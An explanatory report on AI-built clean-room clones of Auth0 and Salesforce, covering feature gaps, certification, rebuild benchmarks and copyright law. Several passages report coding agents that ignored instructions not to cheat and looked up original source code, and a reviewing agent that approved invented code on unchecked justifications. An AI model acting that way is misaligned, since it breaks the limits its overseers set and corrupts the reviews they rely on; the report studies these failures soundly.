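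The standard also allows a weaker method called `plain`, in which the challenge is the same as the verifier. Auth0 accepts only the SHA-256 method. A copy built from the standard alone might accept both, and a test with Auth0's browser SDK would not reveal the difference, because that SDK doesn't use `plain`. To get such details right, the members have to read the vendor's documentation as well as the standard.

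The SDK would not catch some differences that cause problems for the shop. The ID token identifies the customer by a string such as `auth0|581…`, and the shop may have stored her purchases under that string. If ZeroAuthy gave her a new identifier when the shop moved its accounts, the token would still pass every check, but she would not see her tickets.

SalesCompel also has a test laboratory, which compares its behaviour with Salesforce's public API contract. The home page calls it an offline lab, so it apparently doesn't send the same requests to Salesforce. If so, it can show where SalesCompel departs from the contract, but not where Salesforce itself does. The members' rules would allow them to check Salesforce with black-box tests.

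### One person on both sides of the wall

Almost all of ZeroAuthy's commits come from one account. If one person is behind that account, they probably read Auth0's documentation, approved the specification, directed the agents and reviewed their code, which would mean that the people who studied Auth0 were not separated from the people who produced the code.

The agents can still be kept separate. One session reads the documentation and writes the specification, and a new session, with no memory of the first, receives only the specification. This separation is easier to maintain with agents than with people, who can't forget what they have read. But somebody has to make sure that the second session can't reach the documentation, because an agent with internet access that gets stuck on an error may well look up the answer, even if it has been told not to.

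*Clean Room Architecture*, the documentation for another tool for this kind of work, warns that "prompt instructions alone do not form a boundary". That tool gives each role its own folders and sessions, checks the agents' tool use, and quarantines files. OccupySaaS's members promise a "strict firewall", but their five steps don't specify whether it consists of barriers like these or only of instructions.

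Human review can also pass knowledge of the original service to the agent building the copy. A reviewer who knows Auth0 well may tell the agent that a certain error message should read differently. In a strict clean room, that correction would first go into the specification, with a note of its source, and the agent would read it there. One person can follow this rule, but outsiders have only that person's records as evidence.

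How much this matters depends on what the person knows. Phoenix needed its wall because the people on one side had studied IBM's code. If OccupySaaS's members are keeping to their rules, nobody on the project has seen Auth0's server code, and a leak would mostly consist of public documentation, which is a permitted input anyway. The builders might pick up some of its wording, which they shouldn't copy. A leak would be much more serious if the account holder had once worked on Auth0's server, and the members do let former employees of the vendors contribute. A team could give the sensitive parts to colleagues who had never worked there, but a person working alone can't.

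### What has the model already seen?

Even if the sessions were perfectly separated, the agents would still know about Auth0. An agent may work "from the spec alone" in the sense that it reads nothing else during the project, but its model had already learned from a huge amount of public text and code. Auth0 publishes its browser SDK under the MIT License, which lets anyone copy the code if they keep the notice, and the PKCE standard has been public since 2015. Claude's training data very likely included both, though this is an inference because Anthropic does not publish a full list of what it trains on. A current model could probably write the whole exchange described above without any specification. Phoenix wanted a programmer who had never worked with the PC's processor, but every leading AI model has already been trained on material about login software.

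The model therefore doesn't meet Phoenix's standard of a builder who has seen nothing of the original, but it has probably seen only the parts that Auth0 makes public. The SDK handles the customer's side of the exchange and shows which tokens an application will accept. That helps a great deal with building a server, but the SDK doesn't contain Auth0's server code, which Okta keeps private. Auth0 did disclose in 2022 that an outsider had obtained archives of its code from 2020 and earlier, though nothing public shows that any of it ended up in a model's training data.

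The agents may be more likely to copy somebody else's code. Several login servers are open source, including Ory Hydra, which is written in Go, like ZeroAuthy. A model has probably been trained on their code, and an agent could reproduce a passage from one of them without any sign that it had done so. Some of their licences set stricter conditions than the Apache License.

OpenCodeHub's *IP hygiene* describes how another clean-room project guards against this. The project automatically searches every file in its main code for names taken word for word from projects that its developers have decided not to copy. Searching ZeroAuthy for Auth0's names would achieve little, because a drop-in replacement has to use `code_verifier` and `/oauth/token`, and outsiders don't know the names inside Auth0's server. Searching for names from other open-source login servers would make more sense.

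OccupySaaS's members answer such doubts with their rule on public inputs and their provenance records. Those records can show which page of documentation a line of the specification came from, but not what an agent drew from its training. If an agent uses its training to fill a gap in the specification, the copy becomes more compatible, but the records omit the source of that addition.

The members could test how often this happens by leaving some obscure but documented behaviour of Auth0 out of the specification and seeing whether the agents build it anyway. To find out whether ZeroAuthy contains any of Auth0's own code, someone would have to compare the two programs. Okta can do that because it has Auth0's code and can download ZeroAuthy's, but the members of OccupySaaS can't see Auth0's code.

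## How much of Auth0 and Salesforce do the copies reproduce?

ZeroAuthy can already handle logins for a fairly simple website, but it lacks much of what large companies need from Auth0. SalesCompel does little more than store accounts and contacts.

### ZeroAuthy's first release candidate

The early November release candidate, version 1.0.0-rc.1, is written in Go, a language common in server software. It runs as a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs. A company can store its user data in SQLite, PostgreSQL or MySQL. SQLite keeps a whole database in one file, which is handy for a trial on a laptop, but a company with many customers would probably choose PostgreSQL or MySQL.

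The seven Auth0 tools in ZeroAuthy's compatibility notes, as Cornelißen lists them, are:

| Tool | What Auth0's customers use it for |
|---|---|
| auth0-spa-js | Logins in programs that run in the browser |
| auth0-react | The same, for sites built with the React framework |
| nextjs-auth0 | Logins for sites built with the Next.js framework |
| node-auth0 | Requests to Auth0 from JavaScript programs on a server |
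| Auth0.NET | Requests to Auth0 from programs on Microsoft's .NET platform |
| Auth0 CLI | Managing Auth0 with typed commands |
| Deploy CLI | Saving an Auth0 setup as files and loading it into another account |

Shortly before the release candidate, the project's home page named only the first three, which all deal with logins. The later additions test more of the copy. Auth0's *Open Source*, a page of the company's public code, describes Auth0.NET as a client for both the Authentication API and the Management API, so a test with it can also cover creating a user or assigning a role. If the Deploy CLI works unchanged, the ticket shop could use it to save its settings from Auth0 and load them into ZeroAuthy, at least for the features ZeroAuthy has.

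Auth0 has many more tools than these. Okta's list includes SDKs for Android, Flutter, Java, Python, Vue and the Unity game engine. Some probably work with ZeroAuthy too, because they send many of the same requests, but a shop with an Android app would have to test the Android SDK to find out.

### What works and what is missing

The table follows Cornelißen's summary of the project's documentation, with explanations added.

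| Feature | What it does | Who needs it | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenID Connect with PKCE | The standard login exchange | Almost everyone | Works |
| Refresh token rotation | Keeps users logged in and replaces the long-lived token after each use | Apps that people open daily | Works |
| Password, Google and Microsoft logins | Three common ways to log in | Most websites | Works |
| Passwordless login | Lets users log in through an email or text message | Sites whose customers visit rarely and forget passwords | Works |
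| Second factor | Asks for a one-time code after the password, with recovery codes for people who lose their phone | Sites with valuable accounts | Works |
| Management API | Lets programs manage users, roles, organizations and Actions | Customers who automate their administration | Mostly works |
| Passkeys (WebAuthn) | Replace the password with a key on the user's device, unlocked by fingerprint, face or PIN | Sites whose customers already use them, and firms worried about fake login pages | Missing |
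| SAML and WS-Federation | Let an employer's login system vouch for its staff to outside software | Sellers of software to large companies | Missing |
| SCIM | Creates and removes accounts as employees join and leave | Large employers and their software suppliers | Missing |
| LDAP and Active Directory | Connect to an organization's internal directory of staff | Employers whose staff log in with their Windows accounts | Missing |
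| Apple, GitHub and Facebook logins | Let people use an account they already have | Consumer apps, and GitHub for programmers' tools | Missing |
| Back-channel logout | Tells every connected application directly that a user has logged out | Companies with several applications behind one login | Missing |
| CIBA | Lets a user approve on a phone a login that started elsewhere | Banks and call centres | Missing |
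| Token exchange | Swaps a user's token for one that another service accepts | Systems made of many internal services | Missing |

The members plan to add all the missing features, but not in version 1.0, so the finished release will presumably lack them too.

The features in the upper half of the table could serve most of the ticket shop's customers, who log in with a password or a Google account. But if the shop also runs a portal where concert halls check their sales, a large hall will want its staff to log in with their work accounts, usually through SAML. When the hall blocks a former employee's work account, that person also loses access to the sales figures. With ZeroAuthy, the shop would have to give every box-office worker a separate password and rely on the hall to report who has left. Cornelißen concludes that the copy cannot yet replace Auth0 for companies that chose it for SAML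 or passkeys.

The missing social logins affect ordinary customers more directly. Auth0 supports Google, Microsoft, LinkedIn, GitHub and more than 25 other providers, according to Josys, a company that publishes guides to business software. A concert-goer who has always logged in to a ticket shop with Facebook has probably never set a password there. If the shop switched from Auth0 to the copy, she couldn't reach her tickets until the shop gave her another way to log in and linked it to her old account.

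"Mostly works" is the vaguest entry in the table. A count of how many of the Management API's 221 paths ZeroAuthy answers correctly would be more useful. Auth0 also lets customers write Actions, which are pieces of their own code that Auth0 runs at certain points, for example to refuse logins from countries where the shop doesn't sell tickets. A shop that uses Actions would have to test each one, because a server can accept the request to store an Action and still fail to run it the way Auth0 does.

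### What the OpenID certification shows

ZeroAuthy's certification of 18 October covers three profiles, which are parts of the OpenID Connect standard that a login server can meet separately. ("OP", in the names below, stands for OpenID provider, the standard's term for such a server.)

| Profile | What the server has to do |
|---|---|
| Basic OP | Log users in with a short-lived code, as in the ticket shop's exchange |
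| Config OP | Publish its addresses and abilities in a standard file, so that applications can configure themselves |
| Form Post OP | Return the code in a form that the browser submits, instead of in the web address |

The OpenID Foundation's register, *Certified OpenID Providers & Profiles*, has columns for four more profiles, though many websites need none of them. Two cover other ways of returning tokens, one covers applications that register themselves, and one covers logins that start on a third party's site.

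Cornelißen counts the certification as more than a claim by the members, because the OpenID Foundation's own test suite is run against the server. The Foundation writes and maintains the tests, but applicants run them. According to Open Identity Exchange, an industry association, applicants certify that they have done the required testing, and they must be responsible for the software or affiliated with it. The Foundation's *What is Self-Certification* calls the result a formal declaration that an "identified deployment" conforms to a profile. The Foundation chose this approach to keep the process cheap and efficient, according to its *Third-Party Support Certification Policy*. So somebody connected with OccupySaaS ran the tests and vouched for the result, though Cornelißen doesn't mention under what name.

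The suite acts as an application such as the ticket shop. It sends the server valid and invalid requests and checks the answers against the standard. For example, it can use the same login code twice, and the server must refuse the second attempt. Another login-server project, go-oidc-provider, has published its results for the Basic profile in *OFCS conformance status*. Of 35 tests, the server passed 30, the suite skipped two, and three needed a person to confirm something the software couldn't check, such as whether a login screen had appeared.

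These tests have some value for security. The OpenID Foundation's *Testing Your Implementations* says that they help ensure that developers have built a standard's security features correctly. *We are now OpenID Certified™*, from the open-source login server Authelia, says that some competitors of certified software had published vulnerabilities that conformance testing would have caught. It also acknowledges that certification "doesn't outright prove a secure implementation". A server could store passwords in readable form, or allow unlimited guesses, and still answer every request in the Basic profile correctly. Le Monde Informatique has the same reservation about ZeroAuthy, and BornCity notes that ZeroAuthy has no official security certificates.

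A pass also doesn't establish that ZeroAuthy can replace Auth0. Auth0, Okta and Keycloak, a free login server from Red Hat, are all on the register, yet changing an address isn't enough to switch from one to another. Auth0's SDK sends its first request to `/authorize`, while Keycloak receives that request at a different path. The Management API, Actions and the format of Auth0's user identifiers are also outside the standard. For all of these, the evidence of compatibility comes from the project's own SDK tests.

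The certification is more than two weeks older than the release candidate, and the code changed quickly in that time. Cloudentity's *OpenID self-certification*, a vendor's account of the process, says that certifications don't expire. Salesforce's entry in the register, for its own login service, still refers to its "Summer 2015 Release". But the tests are free and open to anyone, so a company can run them itself to check whether the current version of ZeroAuthy passes.

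### What SalesCompel can do

SalesCompel consists of a server written in Go, a PostgreSQL database and a screen for editing records. The home page lists a few features. Users and programs can create, read, change and delete accounts and contacts. A program can look up which fields a record type has, run "limited queries", and use a token to show that it is allowed to make requests. It can also "upsert" a record by an external ID, updating the record if it exists and creating it if it doesn't.

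The upsert lets other programs update accounts using their own customer numbers. The coffee-machine supplier's invoicing program, for example, may identify a law firm only as customer 1047. When the firm moves, the program sends the new address with that number, and SalesCompel updates the matching account, or creates one if none has the number. Without the upsert, the program would first have to search for the firm, and a careless programmer who skipped that step could fill the database with duplicates.

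So SalesCompel could receive contacts from the supplier's website form and keep their addresses up to date, but the list contains nothing for sales. Salesforce stores a possible sale as an "opportunity", with an amount, a stage and an expected closing date, and has other record types for new prospects and customers' complaints. With SalesCompel, a colleague covering for a sick salesperson could look up whom to call at the law firm, but would find the offered price only if someone had typed it into a spare field. The sales manager couldn't add up the orders expected by the end of the quarter.

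A partial copy can also fail on queries. Salesforce has its own query language, in which a program might request the name and phone number of every contact in Lyon. A copy can handle that request and still fail when a program requests the number of contacts in each city, or every account together with its contacts. The members don't say on the home page which queries work, so the supplier would have to test each query its programs send.

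### Why changing the address isn't enough for Salesforce

The coffee-machine supplier's own additions to Salesforce might look like this:

| Customization | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Apex code | Programs in Salesforce's own language, which run on its servers | Calculates the price of a service contract from the number and age of the machines |
| Flow automations | Automatic procedures that staff put together as a diagram, mostly without programming | Assigns each new contact to the salesperson for that district |
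| Custom interfaces | Screens that the customer has designed | Shows a technician all of a client's machines on one page |
| Third-party extensions | Add-ons that other companies sell | Sends contracts out for electronic signature |

None of these carries over to SalesCompel's first version. The ticket shop can switch by changing an address because its code runs outside the login server and only sends requests to it. The supplier's Apex code and Flows run inside Salesforce after a request arrives, so pointing the supplier's website form at SalesCompel would leave them in Salesforce.

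The resulting failure could be hard to notice. Suppose a dentist fills in the form to ask about a machine. Salesforce stores the contact and returns its number, then a Flow assigns the dentist to a salesperson and reminds the salesperson to call within two days. SalesCompel would also store the contact and return a number in the same format, so the form would work and no program would report an error, but nobody would call the dentist. A compatibility test that checks only the server's response would pass.

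Running the customizations in a later version would be a much bigger job than answering requests about contacts. A customer can download its own Apex code, but SalesCompel would need to interpret the language and supply the many built-in functions that Apex programs use. Salesforce documents them publicly, so the members' rules would allow the attempt. Third-party extensions are harder still, because their makers often hide the code from customers. The makers would have to produce versions for SalesCompel themselves, and they have little reason to do so until it has users.

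Older free alternatives have the same problem. SuiteCRM, an open-source CRM with campaigns, quotes, contracts and reports, can import accounts, contacts, prospects and opportunities from Salesforce. But customers have to rewrite their Apex code in PHP, according to os-alt, a directory of open-source alternatives to paid software.

### 150,000 lines of code

Legouge's figure of more than 150,000 lines in three weeks shows how fast AI agents can write code, but it is a poor measure of how much of Auth0 or Salesforce they have reproduced.

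A program can have many lines of code and do very little. If an agent turned each of the 2,567 data definitions in Auth0's Management API into 20 lines of Go, it would produce 51,340 lines, about a third of the total, and the server still couldn't change a user's email address. Go also makes programs longer because programmers usually write three lines to pass on the error after each step that might fail. Tests are worth having, but they add lines without adding features.

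A large amount of other code can't make up for a missing feature that a customer needs. If the concert halls require SAML, the portal can't move to ZeroAuthy, however many lines of code it has. Agents also tend to solve the same small problem separately in several places, so an experienced programmer might improve the code by deleting some of it.

A better measure would be the share of a vendor's documented requests that the copy handles correctly, including invalid ones it should refuse. The members' existing test laboratories could measure this. The figure would still leave out Apex code and Flows, which differ between customers.

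### Where the copies are useful now

The members call ZeroAuthy's release candidate an "early preview" and advise against using it for real customers or staff. As of 23 November, it seems that no newer version has replaced it and no company or independent tester has published an account of running either program. The claims about the seven Auth0 tools therefore still come only from the project.

Cornelißen sees a use for ZeroAuthy today in software testing. Programmers at a company like the ticket shop run automatic tests after every change, and many of those tests have to log in first. The shop might now keep a separate Auth0 account for testing. A local server that responds like Auth0 would replace that account, and the tests would no longer need an internet connection. An error in ZeroAuthy could make a test wrongly fail or pass, but it wouldn't put any customer's password at risk as long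 as the test users are invented.

Cornelißen also suggests using ZeroAuthy to estimate how much work leaving Auth0 would take. Without moving any customers, the shop could point a copy of its website at ZeroAuthy and list everything that stops working. If only the Facebook button fails, the shop may just have to wait for that feature before it moves. If the concert halls' portal fails as well, the shop also needs SAML.

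## How well has AI rebuilt other existing software?

In controlled tests, AI agents have rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines almost perfectly, because they could keep comparing their work with the original. Rebuilds of bigger products, such as Photoshop, have appeared quickly but with large gaps. On this evidence, OccupySaaS's speed is believable, and copying Auth0 is a more realistic goal than copying Salesforce.

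### ArtCraft and the Office clones

Tom's Hardware presented OccupySaaS as the next user revolt after ArtCraft, a set of free programs that imitate Adobe's. *AI Developer Behind Free Photoshop Clones Now Takes On Microsoft Office* (Harper, 2026) reports that ArtCraft's main developer, Brandon Thomas, has worked as a software engineer for 15 years. On 3 October 2026 Thomas announced replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, Illustrator and Premiere. Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones* reports that he made them with Claude Opus 5.5 and was annoyed by Adobe's subscription costs and cancellation fees. Within ten days ArtCraft also had versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The project's home page, *Capable open source tools*, now lists seventeen programs.

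Thomas first projected roughly 100% parity with Adobe within a month, then told Hacker News readers that the programs were "not anywhere close to ready", according to InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026). The project's roadmap estimates that full parity will take another 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours, or 96 to 171 days for one agent working around the clock. Ten agents could finish in 10 to 17 days if the work could be split cleanly among them, but it probably can't.

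Popular AI (2026), in *ArtCraft review*, tried the Adobe replacements and found real, working software. The Photoshop copy could handle layers, masks and filters, and the Illustrator copy was good enough for ordinary drawings. The Photoshop copy's main weakness was exchanging files with the original. A client's Photoshop file might look right when opened but be missing something the designer needs to edit it. The copies of After Effects and InDesign had many of the familiar commands but failed at the tasks professionals use the originals for.

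ArtCraft's developers originally counted how many of Photoshop's features they had built. They later estimated how ready the program was for real work, which gave a much lower figure, about 45%. A feature list for SalesCompel can also overstate progress, since "create a contact" can be finished long before a sales department could use the program.

*Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) describes the Adobe and Office clones of that week as mostly functional. That may be enough for writing letters, but a spreadsheet formula that gives an incorrect result in rare cases can make a budget wrong without anyone noticing.

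### Video games and the end of decomp.dev

Hobbyists have long rebuilt the source code of video games from the finished programs, a practice they call decompilation. Games are distributed as machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor runs, and the hobbyists turn it back into code that people can read and change. In the strictest form, matching decompilation, the new code has to compile into exactly the same bytes as the original game.

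Decompiling even a moderately sized game used to take several people years, according to Encounter, the administrator of decomp.dev, a website where hobbyists shared tools and followed each other's progress. On 15 October 2026, Encounter announced that the site was closing because AI had broken the community. Koebler reports that people with AI subscriptions were taking unfinished projects, having agents complete them, and contributing little in return. Others rushed out barely working versions of games that volunteers were still decompiling. The progress percentages that once motivated volunteers had become "a hollow numbers game".

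Volunteers share the credit for the finished games. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* points out that they had spent five or six years on many of the games, and that AI agents were largely finishing the remaining work.

Maurice Heumann and several helpers spent three months rebuilding a first-person shooter, with AI agents doing most of the work. Heumann doesn't name the game, but Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies it as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, from 2009. Heumann (2026) writes in *500+ Billion Tokens Later* that three agents wrote code during the first month while a fourth reviewed their changes. They got through about 80% of the game. The rebuilt game started, showed its menu and loaded maps, and its code was easy to read.

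Much of the code was also wrong. The agents had invented some of the game's logic, dropped other parts, and replaced a simple memory access with a much slower lookup. The reviewing agent approved many of these changes because it accepted the other agents' justifications in comments without checking them against the game. Heumann concluded that the group had never defined "correct", and that the agents needed an automatic check that would pass or fail each function. According to Tom's Hardware, 83% of the functions now match the original byte for byte. The work took more than 500 billion tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure usage. The cost can't be calculated directly from that number because Heumann's group started out on two subscriptions.

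OccupySaaS's human reviewer, with thousands of new lines to read every day, will also be tempted to trust the agent's explanation.

### Controlled tests

Successful hobby projects get more attention than abandoned ones, so they are a poor guide to how often such attempts fail. Researchers have measured the failure rate by having AI agents rebuild many programs under the same conditions.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI models 200 open-source programs to rebuild. The models could run each original and read its documentation, but they couldn't see its code or use the internet. No model produced a copy that passed every test. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. The models did better on small command-line tools than on large systems such as the video converter FFmpeg.

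The research group Epoch AI and the evaluation organization METR set up a similar test with much larger budgets. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The best copies passed all 2,001 tests except one for a rarely used command for dates.

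| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200, from 212 lines to 2.7 million | 25, including one of 61,461 lines |
| What the agent gets | The original to run, and its documentation | The same, plus sample tests that it can run on its own copy |
| Spending | $3.81 per program on average for Opus 4.7 | $251 for gotree, $2,600 for one of the largest tasks |
| Programs fully rebuilt | None, by any model | Opus 4.7 56%, GPT-5.5 44%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 32% |
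| Where agents failed | Everywhere by the strict standard, and worst on large systems | On every one of the large programs |

The MirrorCode scores are from its launch, as reported in The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The figure of 61,461 lines is for Pkl, a configuration language, and comes from *AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task*, a summary of early results.

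Opus 4.7 was the best model in both tests, but it completed more than half of the programs in MirrorCode and none in ProgramBench. MirrorCode's larger budget must explain part of this gap. Its agents could also score their copies against about two thirds of the tests, on average, while they worked, whereas ProgramBench's agents saw none of the tests. The programs differed too, so the comparison can't show how much each difference mattered.

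A strict pass mark also makes the copies look worse than they are. Half of the programs in ProgramBench have 770 tests or more. If the tests were independent, a copy with a 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 tests would have about a 46% chance (0.999<sup>770</sup>) of passing them all. In MirrorCode, even the failed copies typically passed 90% or more of the tests. How good that is depends on the program, since people could work with a photo editor that lacks a tenth of its filters but not with a login server that mishandles a tenth of its requests.

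Both sets of scores are for older models than the one behind ArtCraft. The Decoder cites Epoch AI's estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored only about 30% on MirrorCode. If models have kept improving at that rate, today's best can probably complete larger programs than Opus 4.7 could.

OccupySaaS's output looks ordinary beside these results. If an agent can rebuild 16,000 lines in 14 hours, it could rebuild 150,000 in five to six days, and the members took three weeks. The comparison is crude because a copy may be longer or shorter than its original, but it suggests that one person with a few agents could have produced the code.

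ProgramBench is also relevant to the members' promise that agents build "from the spec alone". Yang and colleagues repeated the test with four models that had internet access and had been told not to cheat. For three of the four, a panel of AI judges found cheating in 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly by looking up the original source code. The judges often disagreed, so these percentages are rough. An agent building ZeroAuthy could look up the code of open-source login servers in the same way.

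*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) also instructs agents working on ProgramBench to rely on observation alone "even if you recognize what the executable is", but it is hard to check whether they obey.

### Why automatic checks matter so much

TechSpot attributes the success of game decompilation to its "answer key", the game's original bytes. An agent writes a function, compiles it and compares the result with those bytes. If they differ, it changes the code and tries again, and it can repeat this unattended for hours. The method can work even if most attempts are wrong, because the comparison rejects them.

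Without such a check, mistakes stay in the code and the agent builds on them, as happened in Heumann's first month. The lack of a check may also explain why ArtCraft is uneven, because a program can compare two exported pictures, but it takes a person to notice that a brush lags behind the hand.

The members of OccupySaaS have an answer key for some of their work:

| Rebuild | What agents can check against | What the check can miss |
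|---|---|---|
| Video game (matching decompilation) | The bytes of the original | Almost nothing in the functions that match |
| Program in MirrorCode | The output of the original | Unusual cases that nobody tried |
| ZeroAuthy | The OpenID Foundation's test suite and Auth0's SDKs | Features that only Auth0 has, such as Actions |
| SalesCompel | Salesforce's published API contract | Each customer's own Apex code and Flows |

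ZeroAuthy's agents can run the Foundation's test suite after every change and see which tests failed. For missing features that follow open standards, such as passkeys and SAML, they can also work from the standards, which describe in detail what a server has to accept and refuse. So the members' plan to add these features looks realistic. Auth0's own additions to the standards will probably take longer to get right.

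Public tests for a CRM can check only the parts that all customers share, not the rules a company makes for itself, such as how a coffee-machine supplier decides which salesperson gets a new contact.

Agents have more trouble with such private rules even when they can read the code. For *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Specific Labs licensed private code from several businesses and gave agents ten tasks in it, involving things like billing, taxes and moving customers to a new system. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. Ten tasks is a small sample, and changing existing code differs from copying a program, but an agent rebuilding a company's Salesforce system would face the same kind of rules. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects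 of an employee.

A Salesforce customer could build its own test for a copy by recording a month of its requests to Salesforce and the responses, then sending the same requests to the copy and comparing the results. This would expose many differences, but not in what the customer's Flows do afterwards. Salesforce also requires customers to write tests for most of their Apex code before they can use it. Those tests would be valuable to anyone rebuilding the system, but they are also written in Apex, so the copy would first have to be able to run Apex.

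### Observing a service from outside

The results from games and benchmarks are an imperfect guide to how well AI can copy an online service. Someone decompiling a game has the whole program on disk, and an agent in MirrorCode can run the original as many times as it needs. Someone copying Auth0 can reach its server only through the API, and Auth0 limits how many requests a customer may send.

A login server's responses are also harder to compare with the original's. MirrorCode's programs have to produce exactly the same text as the original, but a login server has to issue a different code every time, so a test has to allow for the parts that may vary. Some responses also depend on earlier events. For example, a server may block an account after several wrong passwords, or refuse a token that was valid yesterday. To copy this behaviour correctly, someone has to think of testing it and, in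 cases like the token, wait long enough to see it.

Running the original program helps agents copy it because documentation is never complete. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised version of the benchmark, the four leading agents in the original study spent 23% to 34% of their actions trying things out on the program they were copying. Under OccupySaaS's clean-room rule, the building agents aren't supposed to do this, so they lose some of the feedback that helped agents do well elsewhere. If their specification doesn't cover a case, they have to guess or wait for a spec writer to test the real service and add the answer.

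The benchmarks may also overstate the agents' abilities. The programs in MirrorCode are open source, so a model may remember some of their code from its training. Epoch AI looked for signs of this and found that agents had rebuilt several programs they didn't seem to remember and failed to rebuild some that they did seem to remember. It concluded that memory was not the main factor in the results, but could not rule out that it helped. A model is much less likely to have seen Auth0's or Salesforce's server code.

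In other ways the members have an easier task than the agents in the benchmarks. The vendors' documentation is thorough, and a copy only has to match the responses that a customer's programs rely on to be useful to that customer. The ticket shop may use 15 of the Management API's 221 paths, and it can test all 15.

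## Is it legal to copy a service this way?

Writing a new program that does what Auth0 does is probably legal in both the United States and the European Union, as long as the builders copy none of Okta's code or text. The members of OccupySaaS could more easily get into trouble over things like the terms they accepted when opening a test account, a former employee's knowledge, the names they chose, or a patent they don't know about. The courts also haven't settled who owns code that an AI model wrote, or what happens if that code resembles the model's training data.

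The members answer "Is this legal?" on the project's home page by calling clean-room work a long-established way to build compatible software. They write, "Interoperating with an API is not the same as copying a product," and tell businesses to ask their own lawyers. This is a fair summary of copyright law, but it leaves out contracts and patents.

Neither Okta nor Salesforce seems to have reacted publicly, and there seem to be no news reports of a lawsuit over an AI-made clone of a commercial program as of late November 2026. In *Recreating Adobe*, the legal scholar Guadamuz (2026) wrote that he would not be surprised to see some litigation over the ArtCraft programs.

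### APIs in American copyright law

Copyright protects how an author expresses something, but not the idea or method behind it. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes any "method of operation" from protection. If Auth0 blocks an account after a certain number of wrong passwords, anyone may write a server with the same rule.

The names and structure of the requests are a harder case. Somebody at Auth0 chose the Management API's 221 paths and their parameters, and a drop-in replacement has to copy both exactly.

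The US Supreme Court came close to deciding this in *Google v. Oracle* (2021). When Google built Android, it wanted programmers who knew the Java language to be able to use the commands they already knew. It copied about 11,500 lines of "declaring code" from Java, the lines that give each function its name and state what it takes in. Google wrote the code that does the work itself. The Court ruled by six votes to two that this was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors to decide whether it applies, and a copy of Auth0 would do worse than Android on two of them:

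| Factor | Google's Android | A copy of Auth0 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the copying | To build a new platform for smartphones | To do the same job as the original |
| Nature of what was copied | Declarations, which are further from the core of copyright than most code | Names of requests and parameters, which are similar |
| Amount | 0.4% of the 2.86 million lines in Java's API | The names that customers' programs use, and none of the server code |
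| Effect on the market | Android did not replace Oracle's product | The members want Auth0's customers to switch |

The Court only assumed for the sake of argument that copyright covers declaring code, so it left open whether APIs are protected. If they aren't, copying one doesn't require a fair use defence.

An older case, *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), involved direct competitors. Borland sold a spreadsheet that reproduced all 469 menu commands of Lotus 1-2-3 so that customers could keep using the macros (small programs) they had written for Lotus. A federal appeals court in Boston held that copyright didn't protect the menu commands because they were a method of operation. The Supreme Court split four to four the next year, which left the ruling in place without making it binding elsewhere.

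Okta and Salesforce are both based in San Francisco, where that ruling doesn't bind the courts. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court in Oracle's case, rejected the Boston court's reasoning in 2014 and held that copyright did cover the declarations. It heard the case only because Oracle's original suit included patent claims, which are its speciality. An ordinary copyright appeal from California goes to a different court. If Okta ever sued over the API, it might therefore add a patent claim to get any appeal heard by the Federal Circuit.

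Even so, Okta's case would be difficult. Many of the names come from OAuth 2.0, which Okta doesn't own, and many of Auth0's own additions appear in SDKs that the company publishes under the MIT License.

### Interfaces in European law

European law is clearer. Directive 2009/24/EC, the EU's software copyright law, denies protection to the ideas and principles behind a program, "including those which underlie its interfaces". In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice applied the same rule from an earlier version of the directive.

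SAS Institute sells statistical software, and its customers write their own programs in the SAS language. World Programming, a small British company, built a rival system that could run those programs, so customers could switch without rewriting them. It had studied how SAS's software behaved and read the manuals, but had never seen the source code. The Court held that copyright in a program does not cover its functions, its programming language or the format of its data files, reasoning that protecting these would let a company monopolize ideas.

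This is close to what OccupySaaS does, so Cornelißen calls copying the API the unproblematic part under European law. The ruling would also help a future version of SalesCompel that could run customers' Apex code, because Apex, like the SAS language, is a vendor's own programming language.

The law is different for a program's screens. In a 2010 case about a Czech software association, the Court of Justice held that a program's graphical interface falls outside the software directive but can have ordinary copyright protection if it is original enough. ArtCraft may be more exposed to a claim over its screens than OccupySaaS. *Ein Entwickler kopiert mit KI die Programme von Software-Platzhirschen* (Miller-Aichholz, 2026), an article on the Austrian news site Jetzt, describes ArtCraft's programs as easy to mistake for the originals. ZeroAuthy needs only a login page, and the members forbid copying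 the vendors' interface artwork.

### The wording of the documentation

The specification comes mostly from the vendors' documentation, which has its own copyright. Cornelißen points out that copying the documentation's wording can infringe that copyright even if the resulting program is legal.

American law has distinguished between a text and the method it describes since *Baker v. Selden* (1879). The Supreme Court held that the copyright in Selden's book explaining a bookkeeping system did not stop others from using the system. Similarly, a member may read on Auth0's website that an access token expires after a day and build a server whose tokens do the same.

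World Programming's case shows where the limit is. The High Court in London ruled in 2013, after the Court of Justice had answered its questions, that the company's program did not infringe SAS Institute's copyright. It ruled that the company's manual did, because it followed the wording of SAS's manuals too closely.

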